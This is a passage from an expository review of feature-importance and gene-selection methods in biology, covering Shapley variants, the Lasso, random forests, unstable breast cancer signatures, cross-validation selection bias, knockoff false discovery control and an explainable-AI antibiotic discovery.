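Statisticians call this collider bias. It arises when an analysis holds fixed a variable that two others both influence, here the glucose reading. Chen and colleagues' simulation ruled out this form of the bias, because the drug response came last and could not affect any gene. But when patients are compared with healthy people, the disease itself may have changed the activity of many genes, just as diabetes raises glucose. Martin and Haufe also looked at real measurements of proteins in cells. One protein, PKC, had a slightly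 positive association with the target protein on its own, but its observational Shapley values were mixed or negative.

Their own version, cc-Shapley, treats the other features as if someone had set them by experiment, and it gives breakfast no credit. Computing it requires a diagram of which features cause which. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) covers a different causal version, which also requires a causal model. These methods can correct the bias for a scientist who already knows the causal structure, but a biologist searching through 1,000 genes usually hopes to discover that structure.

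### Spreading credit or selecting genes

The sharpest disagreement with Chen and colleagues is over whether correlated genes should share credit. In *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures*, Reyero Lobo, Neuvial and Thirion (2025) propose that a feature should get zero importance if it adds no information once all the others are known. Shapley values break this rule. In the paper's simulation, two features have a correlation of 0.6, but only one affects the outcome. If importance means the reduction in squared error, the useless feature would get ½ × 0.6² = 18% of the credit. Reyero Lobo and colleagues warn that this can lead to false discoveries, and that picking the highest-ranked features gives no control over how many of them are mistakes.

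The mathematical properties that make Shapley values attractive don't help here. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) uses toy counterexamples to question whether those properties suit feature selection. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions the requirement that the importance of different features add up to a total. That requirement can lower the ranking of a gene with many near-copies. If four genes are almost perfectly correlated, observational Shapley values give each about a quarter of their joint credit, and all four can rank below a weaker gene that has no copies.

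Zheng and Raskutti (2026), in *MinShap*, propose satisfying the stricter rule by taking the smallest contribution that a feature makes in any order, instead of the average. Their example is a chain of three features, which could be genes. Gene A controls gene B, B controls gene C, and C controls the response, with random noise of variance 1 added at each step. Credit here means the variance in the response that a gene explains, which is 1 for A alone, 2 for B alone and 3 for C alone. Once C is known, A and B explain nothing more.

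| | Gene A | Gene B | Gene C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value (average contribution) | 0.33 | 0.83 | 1.83 |
| MinShap (smallest contribution) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Effect on the response of raising the gene by 1, if A controls B and B controls C | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The same effect, if C controls B and B controls A | 0 | 0 | 1 |

A hospital that wants to predict the response from as few measurements as possible needs only gene C, so MinShap gives it the right answer. For a company looking for a drug target, all three genes are equally good if the chain runs from A to C. But the Shapley values rank them unequally, and MinShap would discard A and B.

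Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, therefore replace the choice between model and data with a longer list of questions. Does the model's output depend on a gene? Is the gene associated with the response, and is it still associated once the other genes are known? Do predictions get worse without the gene? Would changing the gene change the response? Gene A is associated with the response but adds nothing to a prediction that already uses C. Whether changing A would affect the response depends on the direction of the chain, which the measurements cannot reveal. If C controlled B and B controlled A, the three genes and the response could have the same correlations, and therefore the same Shapley and MinShap values, but a drug aimed at A would not affect the response. To tell the two cases apart, biologists would have to change gene A in the laboratory and see whether the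 response changed.

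## Choosing disease genes from expression data

A laboratory can change one gene and watch the effect, but it can't do this for every gene that might matter in a disease, so biologists first need a shortlist. They usually draw it from expression data, which record how active each gene is in samples of tissue or blood. A typical study in the early 2000s measured thousands of genes in 10 to 100 samples, according to *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data* (Ambroise and McLachlan, 2002).

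With 100 patients and 5,000 genes, a linear model has 5,000 weights to fit 100 outcomes, so infinitely many sets of weights usually fit the data exactly. Most of these sets predict badly for new patients, and the genes that appear to matter differ from one set to another. Credit data, by contrast, have many more people than features, with about a thousand people per feature in the tests by Blattner and colleagues.

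An early review, *From patterns to pathways* (Slonim, 2002), pointed out that the right analysis depends on the goal of the experiment. A diagnostic test needs only a few genes that predict well, but for researchers looking for a drug target, the list of genes is the result they need.

### From thousands of genes to a few

The Lasso selects genes while it fits a linear model. Tibshirani (1996), in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso*, defined it as the starting value α and the weights β that

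minimise Σᵢ (yᵢ − α − Σⱼ βⱼxᵢⱼ)² subject to Σⱼ |βⱼ| ≤ t

Here yᵢ is the outcome for patient *i*, and xᵢⱼ is the activity of gene *j* in that patient, after rescaling each gene's activity to a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first part is the usual sum of squared errors. The second part requires the absolute values of the weights to add up to no more than t.

If the genes are uncorrelated, the solution is simple. Take the ordinary least-squares weights and move each one towards zero by the same amount, stopping at zero. The amount is whatever makes the total equal t. In this invented example, the ordinary weights have a total size of 1.7 and the budget is 0.8, so each weight moves by 0.3:

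| Gene | Ordinary weight | Lasso weight | Ridge weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.45 |
| B | −0.5 | −0.2 | −0.25 |
| C | 0.2 | 0 | 0.10 |
| D | 0.1 | 0 | 0.05 |

The last column is for ridge regression, an older method that limits the sum of the squared weights. It shrinks all the weights in proportion (here by half) and, as Zou and Hastie note, always keeps every feature. Removing the last bit of a small weight does little to lower the sum of squares. Cutting a weight from 0.1 to 0 lowers it by only 0.01, while cutting one from 0.9 to 0.8 lowers it by 0.17. The Lasso limits the sum of the weights' absolute values instead, and either cut lowers that sum by 0.1.

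Researchers usually choose t by cross-validation. They divide the patients into, say, five parts. For each candidate t, they fit the model on four parts, predict the fifth, and repeat until they have predicted every part once. They then use the t with the lowest error. This picks the best t for prediction, which may not be the best t for finding the right genes.

Tibshirani tried the Lasso on eight clinical measurements of men with prostate cancer, to predict their level of a protein called prostate-specific antigen. It kept three: the volume of the cancer, the weight of the prostate, and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. He then refitted it on 200 bootstrap samples, which are data sets made by randomly resampling the original data. For prostate weight, the middle 90% of the refitted coefficients included zero, so one of the three selections was doubtful even with only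 eight features to choose from.

*Gene Selection for Cancer Classification using Support Vector Machines* (Guyon, Weston and colleagues, 2002) ranks genes by recursive feature elimination. The procedure starts by training a linear support vector machine on all the genes. The machine gives each gene a weight and classifies a sample as cancerous if the weighted sum of its expression levels exceeds a threshold. Training chooses the weights that leave the widest gap between the cancerous and the normal training samples. The procedure then removes the gene whose squared weight is smallest and repeats with the remaining genes. The genes that survive longest rank highest.

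Retraining matters because many genes have nearly identical expression. Suppose two genes with identical expression should have a combined weight of 1, and an unrelated gene should have a weight of 0.6. The machine gives each of the pair 0.5, so both rank below the third gene. After the procedure removes one of the pair and retrains, the other gets the full 1 and outlasts the third gene. The resulting lists are compact, which suits a diagnostic test, but the discarded gene may have been the cause of the disease. Guyon and colleagues, who had both diagnosis and drug discovery in mind, warned that the top genes are not necessarily the most relevant individually and are optimal only as a set.

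A random forest consists of many decision trees that vote. Each tree is trained on a different bootstrap sample, which leaves out about a third of the patients, and each split considers only a random selection of genes. To measure a gene's importance, Breiman shuffled its values among the patients left out of each tree's sample, ran those patients through the tree again and counted the extra errors. If shuffling raises the forest's error rate on these patients from 10% to 15%, the gene's permutation importance is 50%, the relative increase in error.

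If two genes have nearly identical expression, a random forest is more likely than the Lasso to rank both highly. Each split considers only some of the genes, so both get used in different trees. Permutation importance can also detect genes that act only in combination, because shuffling the values of either one breaks the combination.

### Breiman's hepatitis patients

Breiman thought that the most accurate models are usually the hardest to interpret, but he argued that scientists should use them because they give better information. His main evidence came from 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. The data set had 19 features, and he had to find the important ones, which is the same task as choosing disease genes, although none of these features were genes.

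| Model | Features used | Error on held-out patients |
|---|---|---|
| Predict survival for everyone | None | 20.6% |
| Logistic regression | All 19 | 17.4% |
| Logistic regression | 7 and 11 | 22.9% |
| Logistic regression | 12 | 15.7% |
| Logistic regression | 17 | 19.3% |
| Random forest | All 19 | 12.3% |
| Random forest | 12 or 17 alone | 14.3% |

In the logistic regression, features 7 and 11 had the largest weights relative to their uncertainty, but a model with only those two did worse than predicting survival for everyone. In the forest, features 12 and 17 stood out in permutation importance, and either one alone gave most of the forest's accuracy. Using both was no better than using one, because the two were highly correlated.

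That correlation also explained an older result. A Stanford doctor had picked features 6, 12, 14 and 19 as the important ones. The statisticians Persi Diaconis and Bradley Efron repeated a similar selection on 500 bootstrap samples, and none of the four was selected in more than 60% of them, so they advised against taking the choice too seriously. Breiman found that either 12 or 17 appeared in seven of the ten samples for which they had published the selected features. Because selecting one tended to exclude the other, counting them separately would have underrated both.

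However, the correlation does not explain why the logistic regression missed the two variables. When Breiman removed each in turn and refitted the model, little changed.

His genetic example was a set of 81 lymphoma samples of three types, with measurements of 4,682 genes. He ran a forest on all the genes, without filtering any out first. The error rate was low, and the forest gave every gene an importance score, in broad agreement with other machine-learning methods. On a third data set, of 345 people with liver disorders, the forest's measure of similarity between patients showed that the severe cases formed two groups, one with high values on three blood tests and the other with low values. A logistic regression, with one weight per test, would not have revealed this.

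Breiman concluded that higher accuracy goes with more reliable information about the mechanism behind the data, and that weak accuracy can lead to questionable conclusions. His warning about weak accuracy is convincing. The logistic regression had an error of 17.4%, compared with 20.6% from predicting survival for everyone, so it had learned very little and there was no reason to trust its weights. Anyone can make this comparison before interpreting a model.

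The evidence that an accurate model can be trusted is weaker. The forest misclassified about eight fewer of the 155 patients than the full logistic regression did. A logistic regression with feature 12 alone beat the one with all 19, so at least part of the full regression's error came from having too many features, not from its linear form. Above all, nobody knew the right answer for any of the three data sets, so Breiman could show that features 12 and 17 predicted death, but not that they were the correct ones to name.

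### Eight gene lists from the same patients

In 2002 van 't Veer and colleagues published a list of 70 genes whose activity in a breast tumour predicted whether the cancer would soon spread. They ranked genes by their correlation with the outcome in 78 patients, kept the top 70 and tested them on 19 other patients. A follow-up study confirmed the prediction on 295 tumours. Other teams found mostly different genes that also predicted well. One team's list of 456 genes shared only 17 with an extended list of 231 from van 't Veer and colleagues, and only two with a third team's list.

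The teams had used different patients and equipment, but Ein-Dor, Kela and colleagues (2005), in *Outcome signature genes in breast cancer*, ruled this out as the explanation for the mismatch. They applied van 't Veer's method to van 't Veer's own data, with 96 patients and 5,852 genes. After ranking the genes, they built one predictor from the top 70, another from the genes ranked 71 to 140, and so on. Seven of the lower sets predicted as well as the top one, including the genes ranked 701 to 770. When they repeated this with 1,000 random choices of training patients, at least one lower set equalled the top 70 more than 70% of the time.

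Which genes ranked in the top 70 depended heavily on which patients were in the study. When Ein-Dor and colleagues ranked the genes using different subsets of 77 of the 96 patients, two lists shared an average of 33.7 of their 70 genes, although any two subsets had at least 58 patients in common. With bootstrap samples, which imitate recruiting new patients, the average overlap fell to 12.2 genes.

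The cause was that many genes were correlated with the outcome about equally strongly. Ein-Dor and colleagues found 1,234 genes related to the outcome at a false discovery rate of 10%, which means that about 10% of them are expected to be false findings and about 1,100 should be truly related. The strongest correlations were between 0.3 and 0.5, and with 77 patients each was uncertain by about 0.1. A gene with a true correlation of 0.35 can therefore easily rank above one with a true correlation of 0.45 by chance.

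Breiman himself gave the name "Rashomon effect" to the existence of many different models that are about equally good. The effect limits his argument here, because accuracy cannot be used to choose among eight gene lists whose predictors are equally accurate. The lower-ranked sets also contained genes with known roles in cancer, such as NRAS, which ranked 260th.

Ein-Dor and colleagues therefore recommended treating prediction and discovery as separate tasks. A short list can predict well because the errors of individual genes average out, but researchers looking for drug targets should search the whole set of survival-related genes. Even that search might miss a driver gene if breast cancer consists of several diseases, each driven by its own gene, because the driver of one disease may correlate only weakly with survival across all patients. Adding more patients of every kind would not move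 it to the top of the ranking.

Lists with different genes can still predict similar outcomes or involve the same groups of related genes. MDedge's *Four Gene Profiles Predict Similar Ca Outcomes* reports that four of five gene profiles largely agreed on the likely outcomes of 295 women. *Pathway analysis reveals functional convergence of gene expression profiles in breast cancer* compares the 70-gene list with one derived from wound healing. The lists share only two genes, but 142 groups of related genes are enriched in both. Such agreement suggests that the lists measure some common process.

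### Random genes that predict survival

Venet, Dumont and Detours (2011), in *Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome*, tested three sets of genes that had nothing to do with cancer. One came from a study of laughter after meals, one from the brains of mice that had suffered social defeat, and one from work on where in the body skin cells come from. All three were significantly associated with survival in a group of 295 breast cancer patients.

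"Most Random Gene Expression Signatures Are Significantly Associated with Breast Cancer Outcome" (Venet et al., 2011) compared each of 47 published breast cancer signatures with 1,000 random sets of the same number of genes. Twenty-eight of the signatures were not significantly better than random sets at predicting survival, and 11 were worse than the median random set. Over 90% of random sets with more than 100 genes were significantly associated with survival.

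Both published and random gene sets are associated with survival because fast-growing tumours are more dangerous and cell division affects the activity of thousands of genes. Venet and colleagues built an index of cell division from genes that rise and fall together with PCNA, a standard marker of it, in healthy tissue. In the tumours, 58% of all measured genes were correlated with this index. After the researchers adjusted for it, nearly all of the association with survival disappeared for both kinds of gene set. Removing the known cell-division genes from a set was not enough to correct the problem, because so many other genes are also correlated with cell division. The researchers compare this to finding that people live longer in countries with more television sets, when the cause is wealth.

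This is a more serious objection to Breiman than unstable gene lists are. A predictor made of randomly chosen genes can be accurate because it measures something real, and still give no reason to study those genes in particular. A signature should therefore have to predict better than randomly chosen genes, not just better than chance.

*A Tumor initiating cell-enriched prognostic signature for HER2+:ERα− breast cancer* replies that the three odd gene sets had fairly weak effects and that Venet and colleagues tried them on only one group of patients, whereas a signature with a real biological basis would predict survival in several. Testing on new patients does expose some false findings. The same article describes signatures that a computer had optimised on one group, which gave spectacular results in that group but none in others.

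Venet and colleagues repeated their main comparison on a second group of patients, and most published signatures again failed to beat the best 5% of random ones. A gene set that merely tracks cell division should predict survival in any new group, because cell division itself does. Testing a signature on new patients can therefore show that its link to survival was a coincidence, but not that the link comes from a shared cause such as cell division.

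Breast cancer may be an unusually bad case. *A multi-gene signature predicts outcome in patients with pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* describes a similar experiment with over five million random gene sets. Only 1,138 of them, fewer than one in 4,000, predicted survival in each of three groups of patients, and none did so in a fourth. Someone who tries enough random sets will still find some that predict survival in all three groups.

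### Genes chosen before the test

Some predictors look accurate only because of how researchers tested them. Guyon and colleagues reported that two genes were enough to classify leukaemia samples without error, and that four genes classified colon samples with 98% accuracy. They used leave-one-out cross-validation, which trains on all samples but one, predicts that one, and repeats this for every sample. Ambroise and McLachlan objected that Guyon and colleagues had already used the left-out samples to choose the genes.

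Among 2,000 genes unrelated to a disease, about 100 will pass a significance test at the 5% level by chance. If the selection uses all the samples, these chance associations will reflect every sample, including the one meant for testing.

To measure the effect, Ambroise and McLachlan applied Guyon's procedure to the colon data (40 tumours and 22 normal samples, with 2,000 genes). They divided the samples into random halves, chose the genes and trained the model on one half, tested it on the other, and repeated this 50 times. The average error was never below 15%, however many genes they kept. Training on only half the samples accounts for some of this error, but with all 62 they still estimated the bias at 10 to 15 percentage points. The bias was smaller for leukaemia, where the two types are easier to tell apart.

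Ambroise and McLachlan also created 20 data sets by randomly shuffling the labels of the colon samples, so that no gene could be informative. The faulty cross-validation gave an error of about 10% with eight genes and close to zero with 128. When they chose the genes afresh in each round, without using the samples set aside, the estimated error was between 40% and 45%, about the same as guessing.

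The remedy is to repeat the whole gene selection inside every round of cross-validation. Each round then tends to produce a different list that shares at most a few genes with the original. Proper cross-validation therefore estimates how well a procedure predicts, but does not show whether any particular list is right.

*A comparison of univariate and multivariate gene selection techniques for classification* found the bias in a fairly large number of papers published after it was discovered, and also cites an erratum by Guyon. A related mistake is to try many methods and report only the best result. *Optimal classifier selection and negative bias in error rate estimation* tests ten classification methods on real expression data and describes the effect of picking the best one as drastic. Breiman's argument needs an unbiased estimate of accuracy, which neither practice gives.

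### Three studies from 2026

Researchers now often run several algorithms on the same data and keep the genes that most of them select. *An Exploratory Transcriptomic Classification Model for Psoriasis* (Liu, Fu and colleagues, 2026) does this for a skin disease. *Integration of transcriptomics and machine learning to explore inflammatory characteristics* (Gu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studies nasal polyps that contain many eosinophils, a type of white blood cell. *Machine learning identifies PPARG as a diagnostic biomarker for sepsis* (Ji, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) looks for signs of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection.

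| | Psoriasis | Nasal polyps | Sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data for choosing genes | Two merged sets of skin samples | Tissue from 22 people | 354 blood samples from 143 patients and 30 healthy people |
| Selection by machine learning | Eight algorithms compared, then permutation importance in boosted trees | Six algorithms, including the Lasso and a forest, with Shapley rankings | Genes that both the Lasso and a forest selected |
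| Genes reported | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| AUC on the original data | 0.966 | 0.863 to 0.991 for single genes | 0.974 |
| Check on new samples | AUC of 0.811 in blood from 74 people | Gene activity in 53 tissue samples | AUC of 0.953 in 802 people |

Liu and colleagues write that selection bias probably made their cross-validated AUCs too high, because they had used the full training data to reduce thousands of genes to 25 before any cross-validation. Their five-gene model did worse in the independent group, but it is unclear how much of the drop was due to this bias. They had also trained the model on skin and tested it on blood, which is a hard test for any set of genes.

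It is also uncertain what the five genes indicate. Skin cells multiply too fast in psoriasis, and Liu and colleagues describe the set as linked to cell growth as well as cell death. Because 3,707 genes differ in expression between psoriatic and healthy skin, many other sets of five might do equally well. Comparing the five with random sets of those genes would help to settle this.

The polyp study shows how much a gene list can depend on the algorithm. Gu and colleagues gave 18 preselected genes to six algorithms, using data from 9 patients and 8 controls. The Lasso dropped the gene NCF4, while the forest gave it one of the highest importance scores. NCF4 is strongly correlated with two genes that the Lasso kept, NCF2 and RAC2, so this is the same substitution that Breiman found in the hepatitis data. Gu and colleagues added up the importance scores from all six algorithms, and NCF4 ranked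 fifth on the final list.

Combining algorithms in this way protects against the quirks of any one of them, but not against anything unusual about the 17 people, because every algorithm learned from the same 17. Gu and colleagues also acknowledge that they screened the genes on the full group beforehand, and they present the rankings as exploratory. Shapley values don't change this, because even the observational version can't identify a gene that the screening removed.

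Of the three, Ji and colleagues have the strongest evidence that their genes predict sepsis. Their AUC hardly fell in a separate set of 760 patients and 42 healthy people. Their AUC on the original data is less informative, because they seem to have chosen the genes before setting aside a validation set, and because many patients had given several samples, so the same patient's samples could have ended up in both the training and validation sets. Both groups also compared people in intensive care with healthy people. The expression of many genes presumably differs between the two for reasons other than sepsis, and a doctor needs to distinguish sepsis from other severe illnesses.

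### What would make a list credible

A researcher can check the stability of a gene list without collecting new data by repeating the entire selection on many resamples of the data and reporting how often each gene appears. Ein-Dor and colleagues recommend this for every arbitrary decision in an analysis, such as which patients to train on. A gene that appears in 95% of the lists deserves more attention than one that appears in 20%.

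The count should treat genes with nearly identical expression as a group. If the Lasso always keeps just one or the other of two such genes, each will appear in about half the lists and look unreliable, although every list contains one of them. Once they are grouped, the biologist can test both in the laboratory.

A stable gene list can also be wrong. *The Influence of Feature Selection Methods on Accuracy, Stability and Interpretability* describes two selection methods that gave more stable lists than choosing genes at random, but less accurate predictions. They kept selecting genes with low activity and a few extreme values, almost regardless of which patients were ill. Stability also doesn't show what share of the list is likely to be false, which requires separate error control.

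Independent patients are a better test if the researchers fix the genes and their weights beforehand. Refitting the model on the new patients tests only whether some combination of the genes is predictive, which is a much easier test to pass. The new group should include people with similar diseases, and the signature should predict better than random gene sets of the same size. If it predicts only as well as the random sets, it may still be useful to a hospital, but the choice of genes has no support.

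Gu and colleagues measured their five genes in the laboratory in 53 more tissue samples and confirmed that the genes were generally more active in this type of polyp. The original difference, found in 22 people, is therefore unlikely to be due to chance. But inflamed tissue contains more immune cells, and genes active in those cells will appear more active whether or not they contribute to the disease.

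Ji and colleagues also ran an experiment in which they exposed mouse immune cells to a bacterial toxin. The toxin lowered the amount of PPARG, the protein made by their leading gene, and the drop depended on CD14, a receptor that detects the toxin. This is evidence that CD14 affects PPARG, but it doesn't establish whether PPARG affects sepsis. PPARG activity was also higher in patients with worse organ failure, whereas the toxin reduced it in the mouse cells. To settle PPARG's role in sepsis, researchers would need to raise or lower PPARG itself in infected animals.

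## Finding genes and drugs with neural networks

Biologists can raise or lower PPARG in infected animals, and the result won't depend on how PPARG got onto the list. If they can check every suggestion this way, perhaps they don't need a model they can follow and could use a neural network to make the suggestions. They would still want to limit the share of false suggestions, since each one costs money to test. Geneticists have long had a way to limit false findings, but it relies on one of the simplest models in statistics.

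### One DNA variant at a time

People's DNA differs at millions of positions. Most of these positions have two versions, and because everyone inherits one set of DNA from each parent, a person has 0, 1 or 2 copies of a given version. A genome-wide association study tests each such variant separately for a link with a trait. For body mass index, *The Impact of ACEs on BMI* uses a regression that in simplified notation is:

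BMI = a + b × G + c × age + d × sex + other adjustments + ε

Here G is the number of copies, ε is noise, and the other adjustments include five measures of ancestry. If b is 0.3, each copy is associated with a BMI 0.3 higher. The software fits this regression for each variant in the genome in turn. For a disease, researchers use logistic regression and report an odds ratio. Each fit yields an effect size, a standard error and a p-value, as *Performing post-genome-wide association study analysis* explains. The p-value is the probability of an association at least as strong as the one observed if the variant had no link with the trait.

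In many fields a p-value below 0.05 counts as significant. Among a million variants with no link to the trait, about 50,000 would pass that test by chance. Geneticists therefore use a threshold of 5 × 10⁻⁸, which is 0.05 divided by a million. This keeps the chance of even one false finding in the whole study to about 5%. *Genome-Wide Association Studies of Hypertension* credits Risch and Merikangas with proposing the threshold.

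The million is an estimate of the number of independent tests, which is smaller than the number of variants because people inherit neighbouring variants together. *The Framingham Heart Study 100K SNP genome-wide association study resource* gives the calculation for people of European descent. Testing every common variant in a stretch of 500,000 DNA letters amounts to about 150 independent tests, and the genome has about 6,000 such stretches, which makes about 900,000 tests. Other data can justify a different threshold. *Genetic Determinants of Telomere Length in African American Youth* counted 431,896 independent tests among 7.5 million variants and arrived at a threshold of 1.2 × 10⁻⁷.

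This method gives geneticists much of what people want from an interpretable model, since they can read the effect of each variant and know the error rate of the whole list. But it can miss combinations of variants entirely. *Panning for Gold* (Candès, Fan and colleagues, 2016) gives an extreme example with two features, which could be variants. Half of all people have each variant, independently of the other, and the trait occurs in everyone with exactly one of the two and in no one else. Testing either variant alone finds nothing, because half of the people with it have the trait and so do half of those without it.

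The test also cannot separate a variant that affects the trait from neighbouring variants that people inherit with it, as Sesia, Katsevich and colleagues (2020) point out in *Multi-resolution localization of causal variants across the genome*. Larger samples make this worse, because more of the neighbours then pass the threshold. Even a variant that does affect the trait may lie outside any gene and act on a distant one, so the test doesn't show which gene is responsible.

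### A fake copy of every feature

Non-linear models can pick up combinations of features, but Lu, Fan and colleagues noted in *DeepPINK* (2018) that nobody knew how to compute a meaningful p-value for a feature in a deep neural network. The knockoffs method controls the false discovery rate without p-values. Barber and Candès introduced it for linear models in 2015, and Candès and colleagues extended it to models of any kind.

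Researchers start by making a fake copy, or knockoff, of every feature. They do this without looking at the outcome, so the copies contain no information about it beyond what the real features provide. The copies must also resemble the originals closely enough that swapping any set of features with their copies leaves the joint distribution of all the features and copies unchanged.

Shuffling each feature's values among the patients, instead of using knockoffs, can produce false findings. Suppose gene A drives a disease and gene B does not, but B has a correlation of 0.8 with A. A shuffled version of B has no correlation with A, so the real B would look more important than the shuffled version and would wrongly count as a finding. A knockoff of B also has a correlation of 0.8 with A, so the real B would not look more important than its knockoff.

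If the two genes are normally distributed, one standard method gives each copy a correlation of 0.6 with its original. If the correlation between the genes is 0.99, the correlation between each copy and its original rises to 0.98. The copy is then almost identical to the original, so even a gene that is a true cause is hard to distinguish from its copy.

The second step is to fit a model to the real features and the copies together. It can be a Lasso, a random forest or a neural network, as long as the procedure treats originals and copies alike. The model gives each real feature *j* an importance Zⱼ and its copy an importance Z̃ⱼ, and the researchers take the difference:

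Wⱼ = Zⱼ − Z̃ⱼ

If a feature adds no information about the outcome once all the others are known, its W is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of copies that lead their originals by at least *t* is therefore a cautious estimate of how many of these uninformative features lead their copies by at least *t*.

In the last step, the researchers choose the false discovery rate they will accept, q, and compute the cut-off:

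τ = the smallest t > 0 for which (1 + number of features with Wⱼ ≤ −t) / (number of features with Wⱼ ≥ t) ≤ q

They report every feature whose W is at least τ. The extra 1 makes the estimate slightly pessimistic, and the proof that the false discovery rate stays at or below q depends on it. In this invented example, q is 0.2:

| Cut-off t | Real features ahead by at least t | Copies ahead by at least t | Estimated share of false findings |
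|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 | 0 | (1 + 0)/6 = 0.17 |
| 4 | 8 | 1 | (1 + 1)/8 = 0.25 |
| 3 | 10 | 1 | (1 + 1)/10 = 0.20 |
| 2 | 11 | 3 | (1 + 3)/11 = 0.36 |

The smallest cut-off that meets the target is 3, so the researchers report ten features. On average over many such studies, at most a fifth of the reported features will be false. Any one list may contain a higher share of false features, and the researchers cannot tell from the calculation which of the ten are false.

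Candès and colleagues, like Reyero Lobo and colleagues, count a finding as false if the feature adds no information about the response once the other features are known. So a gene that affects the response only through other measured genes would count as a false finding, even if it were a good drug target.

The guarantee holds for any relationship between features and outcome and for any number of features, but it assumes that researchers know the joint distribution of the features. Candès and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden of knowledge, because traditional methods assume a form for how the outcome depends on the features and little about the features themselves. The new assumption suits genetics, where many studies have recorded the same variants in people with many different traits. It is more doubtful for a study that measures 5,000 gene activities in 100 patients.

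*Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes making the copies as the most challenging part of the method. In *Deep Knockoffs*, Romano, Sesia and Candès (2018) train a neural network to make approximate copies when the distribution is unknown. They refine the network until swapping originals and copies makes as little measurable difference as possible. The error rate then depends on how good the approximation is.

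### Knockoffs in use

Lu and colleagues first fed the real features and their knockoff copies into an ordinary neural network. This produced few false findings, but often few findings of any kind. They then developed DeepPINK, which adds a layer that joins each feature to its own copy. The two start with equal weights, so training has to give one more weight than the other.

They compared the methods on simulated data from 1,000 cases, in which the outcome depended on the cube of a weighted sum of ten features. The table shows the average share of those ten that each method found, at a target false discovery rate of 20%:

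| Model | 50 features in total | 400 features | 3,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepPINK | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Ordinary neural network | 89% | 0% | 31% |
| Random forest | 0% | 5% | 17% |
| Linear support vector machine | 81% | 1% | 0% |

All four met the target in these tests. A controlled error rate doesn't show that a method is useful, because a method can achieve one by never reporting anything.

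Lu and colleagues also looked for mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs. For the drug APV, DeepPINK selected 18 mutations, and all 18 were on an existing list of mutations associated with treatment by drugs of the same class. For nine of 13 drugs, it found at least as many listed mutations as a linear version of knockoffs. The list is a useful check because it did not come from the network. However, the theoretical guarantee did not strictly apply, because the method for making the copies assumed normally distributed features and a mutation is either present or absent.

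Neural networks add instability because training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can select different features. *GRIP2* (2026), a newer knockoff method, also measures how much the selected features overlap across repeated runs. A list of features does not show which of them act together. *Knockoffs-based False Discovery Rate Control and Simplification for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) cites DeepROCK, which instead controls errors in a list of interactions between features.

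The largest genetic applications have used simpler models. Sesia and colleagues analysed 591,513 variants in 350,119 unrelated British people from the UK Biobank, a large health database. They grouped neighbouring variants into blocks and fitted a linear model similar to the Lasso. For the number of platelets in the blood, they found 1,460 blocks with an average width of 226,000 DNA letters, at a false discovery rate of 10%. They could narrow only 143 findings to a single variant. A refined version of a test that examines one variant at a time found 723 regions, or 428 after they merged overlapping ones.

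Part of the difference comes from accepting more errors. A false discovery rate of 10% allows for about 146 false blocks among the 1,460, while the usual threshold is meant to avoid even one. Sesia and colleagues think such a strict threshold is inappropriate for traits influenced by hundreds of variants.

To check the findings, they repeated the analysis of height on only 30,000 people and compared the results with those of the single-variant test on 459,000. Of the 121 blocks found with knockoffs, 8 (6.6%) did not reappear in the larger test, which is within the target of 10%. With an ordinary false discovery rate correction to the single-variant p-values, 203 of 714 findings (28%) did not reappear. The smaller group was part of the larger one, so this was not an independent replication, but it suggests that knockoffs controlled errors much better.

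The knockoff copies came from a hidden Markov model, a standard description of how people inherit neighbouring variants together. The model is less accurate for rare variants and does not allow for mixed ancestry, so the study analysed only one population. With q at 0.1, the formula's ratio can be at most 0.1. Even if no copy scores higher than its original, the ratio is 1 divided by the number of findings, so the method needs at least ten findings to report any. As a result, knockoffs found no regions for glaucoma, while the single-variant test found five.

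Genetic data have a great advantage over data on gene activity because a disease does not change the DNA a person inherited. Sesia and colleagues argue that their tests therefore lead to variants that cause the trait, provided no unmeasured factor affects the results. *Interpretable machine learning for genomics* describes how Bates and colleagues went further by comparing children with their parents. A child inherits one of each parent's two versions of a gene at random, so the comparison comes close to a randomised experiment.

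Knockoffs have also identified new candidates in Alzheimer's disease. *Robust inference with GhostKnockoffs in genome-wide association studies* combines nine genetic studies and reports 41 regions at a false discovery rate of 10%, including 23 that conventional tests had missed. About four of the 41 could be false. Linking the variants to genes required a separate analysis that used other databases and measurements of gene activity in 143,793 cell nuclei from human brains. Knockoffs therefore help with combinations and correlated neighbours, but a biologist still has to find out which gene a variant acts on.

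### A class of antibiotics

In 2023 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology reported in *Nature* that it had found a new class of antibiotics by examining a neural network's predictions. Wong and Collins (2023) summarise the work in *'Explainable' AI identifies a new class of antibiotics*. The team first tested 39,312 compounds in the laboratory to see whether they stopped the growth of *Staphylococcus aureus*, a bacterium that causes abscesses and sepsis. It also tested whether they killed three types of human cell.

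The team used these results to train graph neural networks, which take a molecule's atoms and bonds as input. It then used the networks to predict the activity and toxicity of 12,076,365 other compounds, and kept the 3,646 that looked active, harmless to human cells, unlike known antibiotics, and suitable as drugs.

The team then looked for the part of each molecule responsible for its high score, which it called the rationale. A search program repeatedly removes atoms and bonds from the molecule and runs the network on what remains. For example, if a 30-atom molecule scores 0.9 and a 12-atom piece of it still scores 0.8, the piece is a good candidate for the rationale. Like interventional Shapley values, this post hoc explanation can depend on unrealistic inputs, because the fragments may be unlike anything in the network's training data.

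Here the researchers could test the explanation by experiment. They computed rationales for 380 of the compounds, tested those compounds in the laboratory, and focused on one rationale that two of them shared. Both compounds worked against bacteria resistant to several drugs, including methicillin-resistant *S. aureus* (MRSA). One also reduced MRSA infections in two types of mouse experiment.

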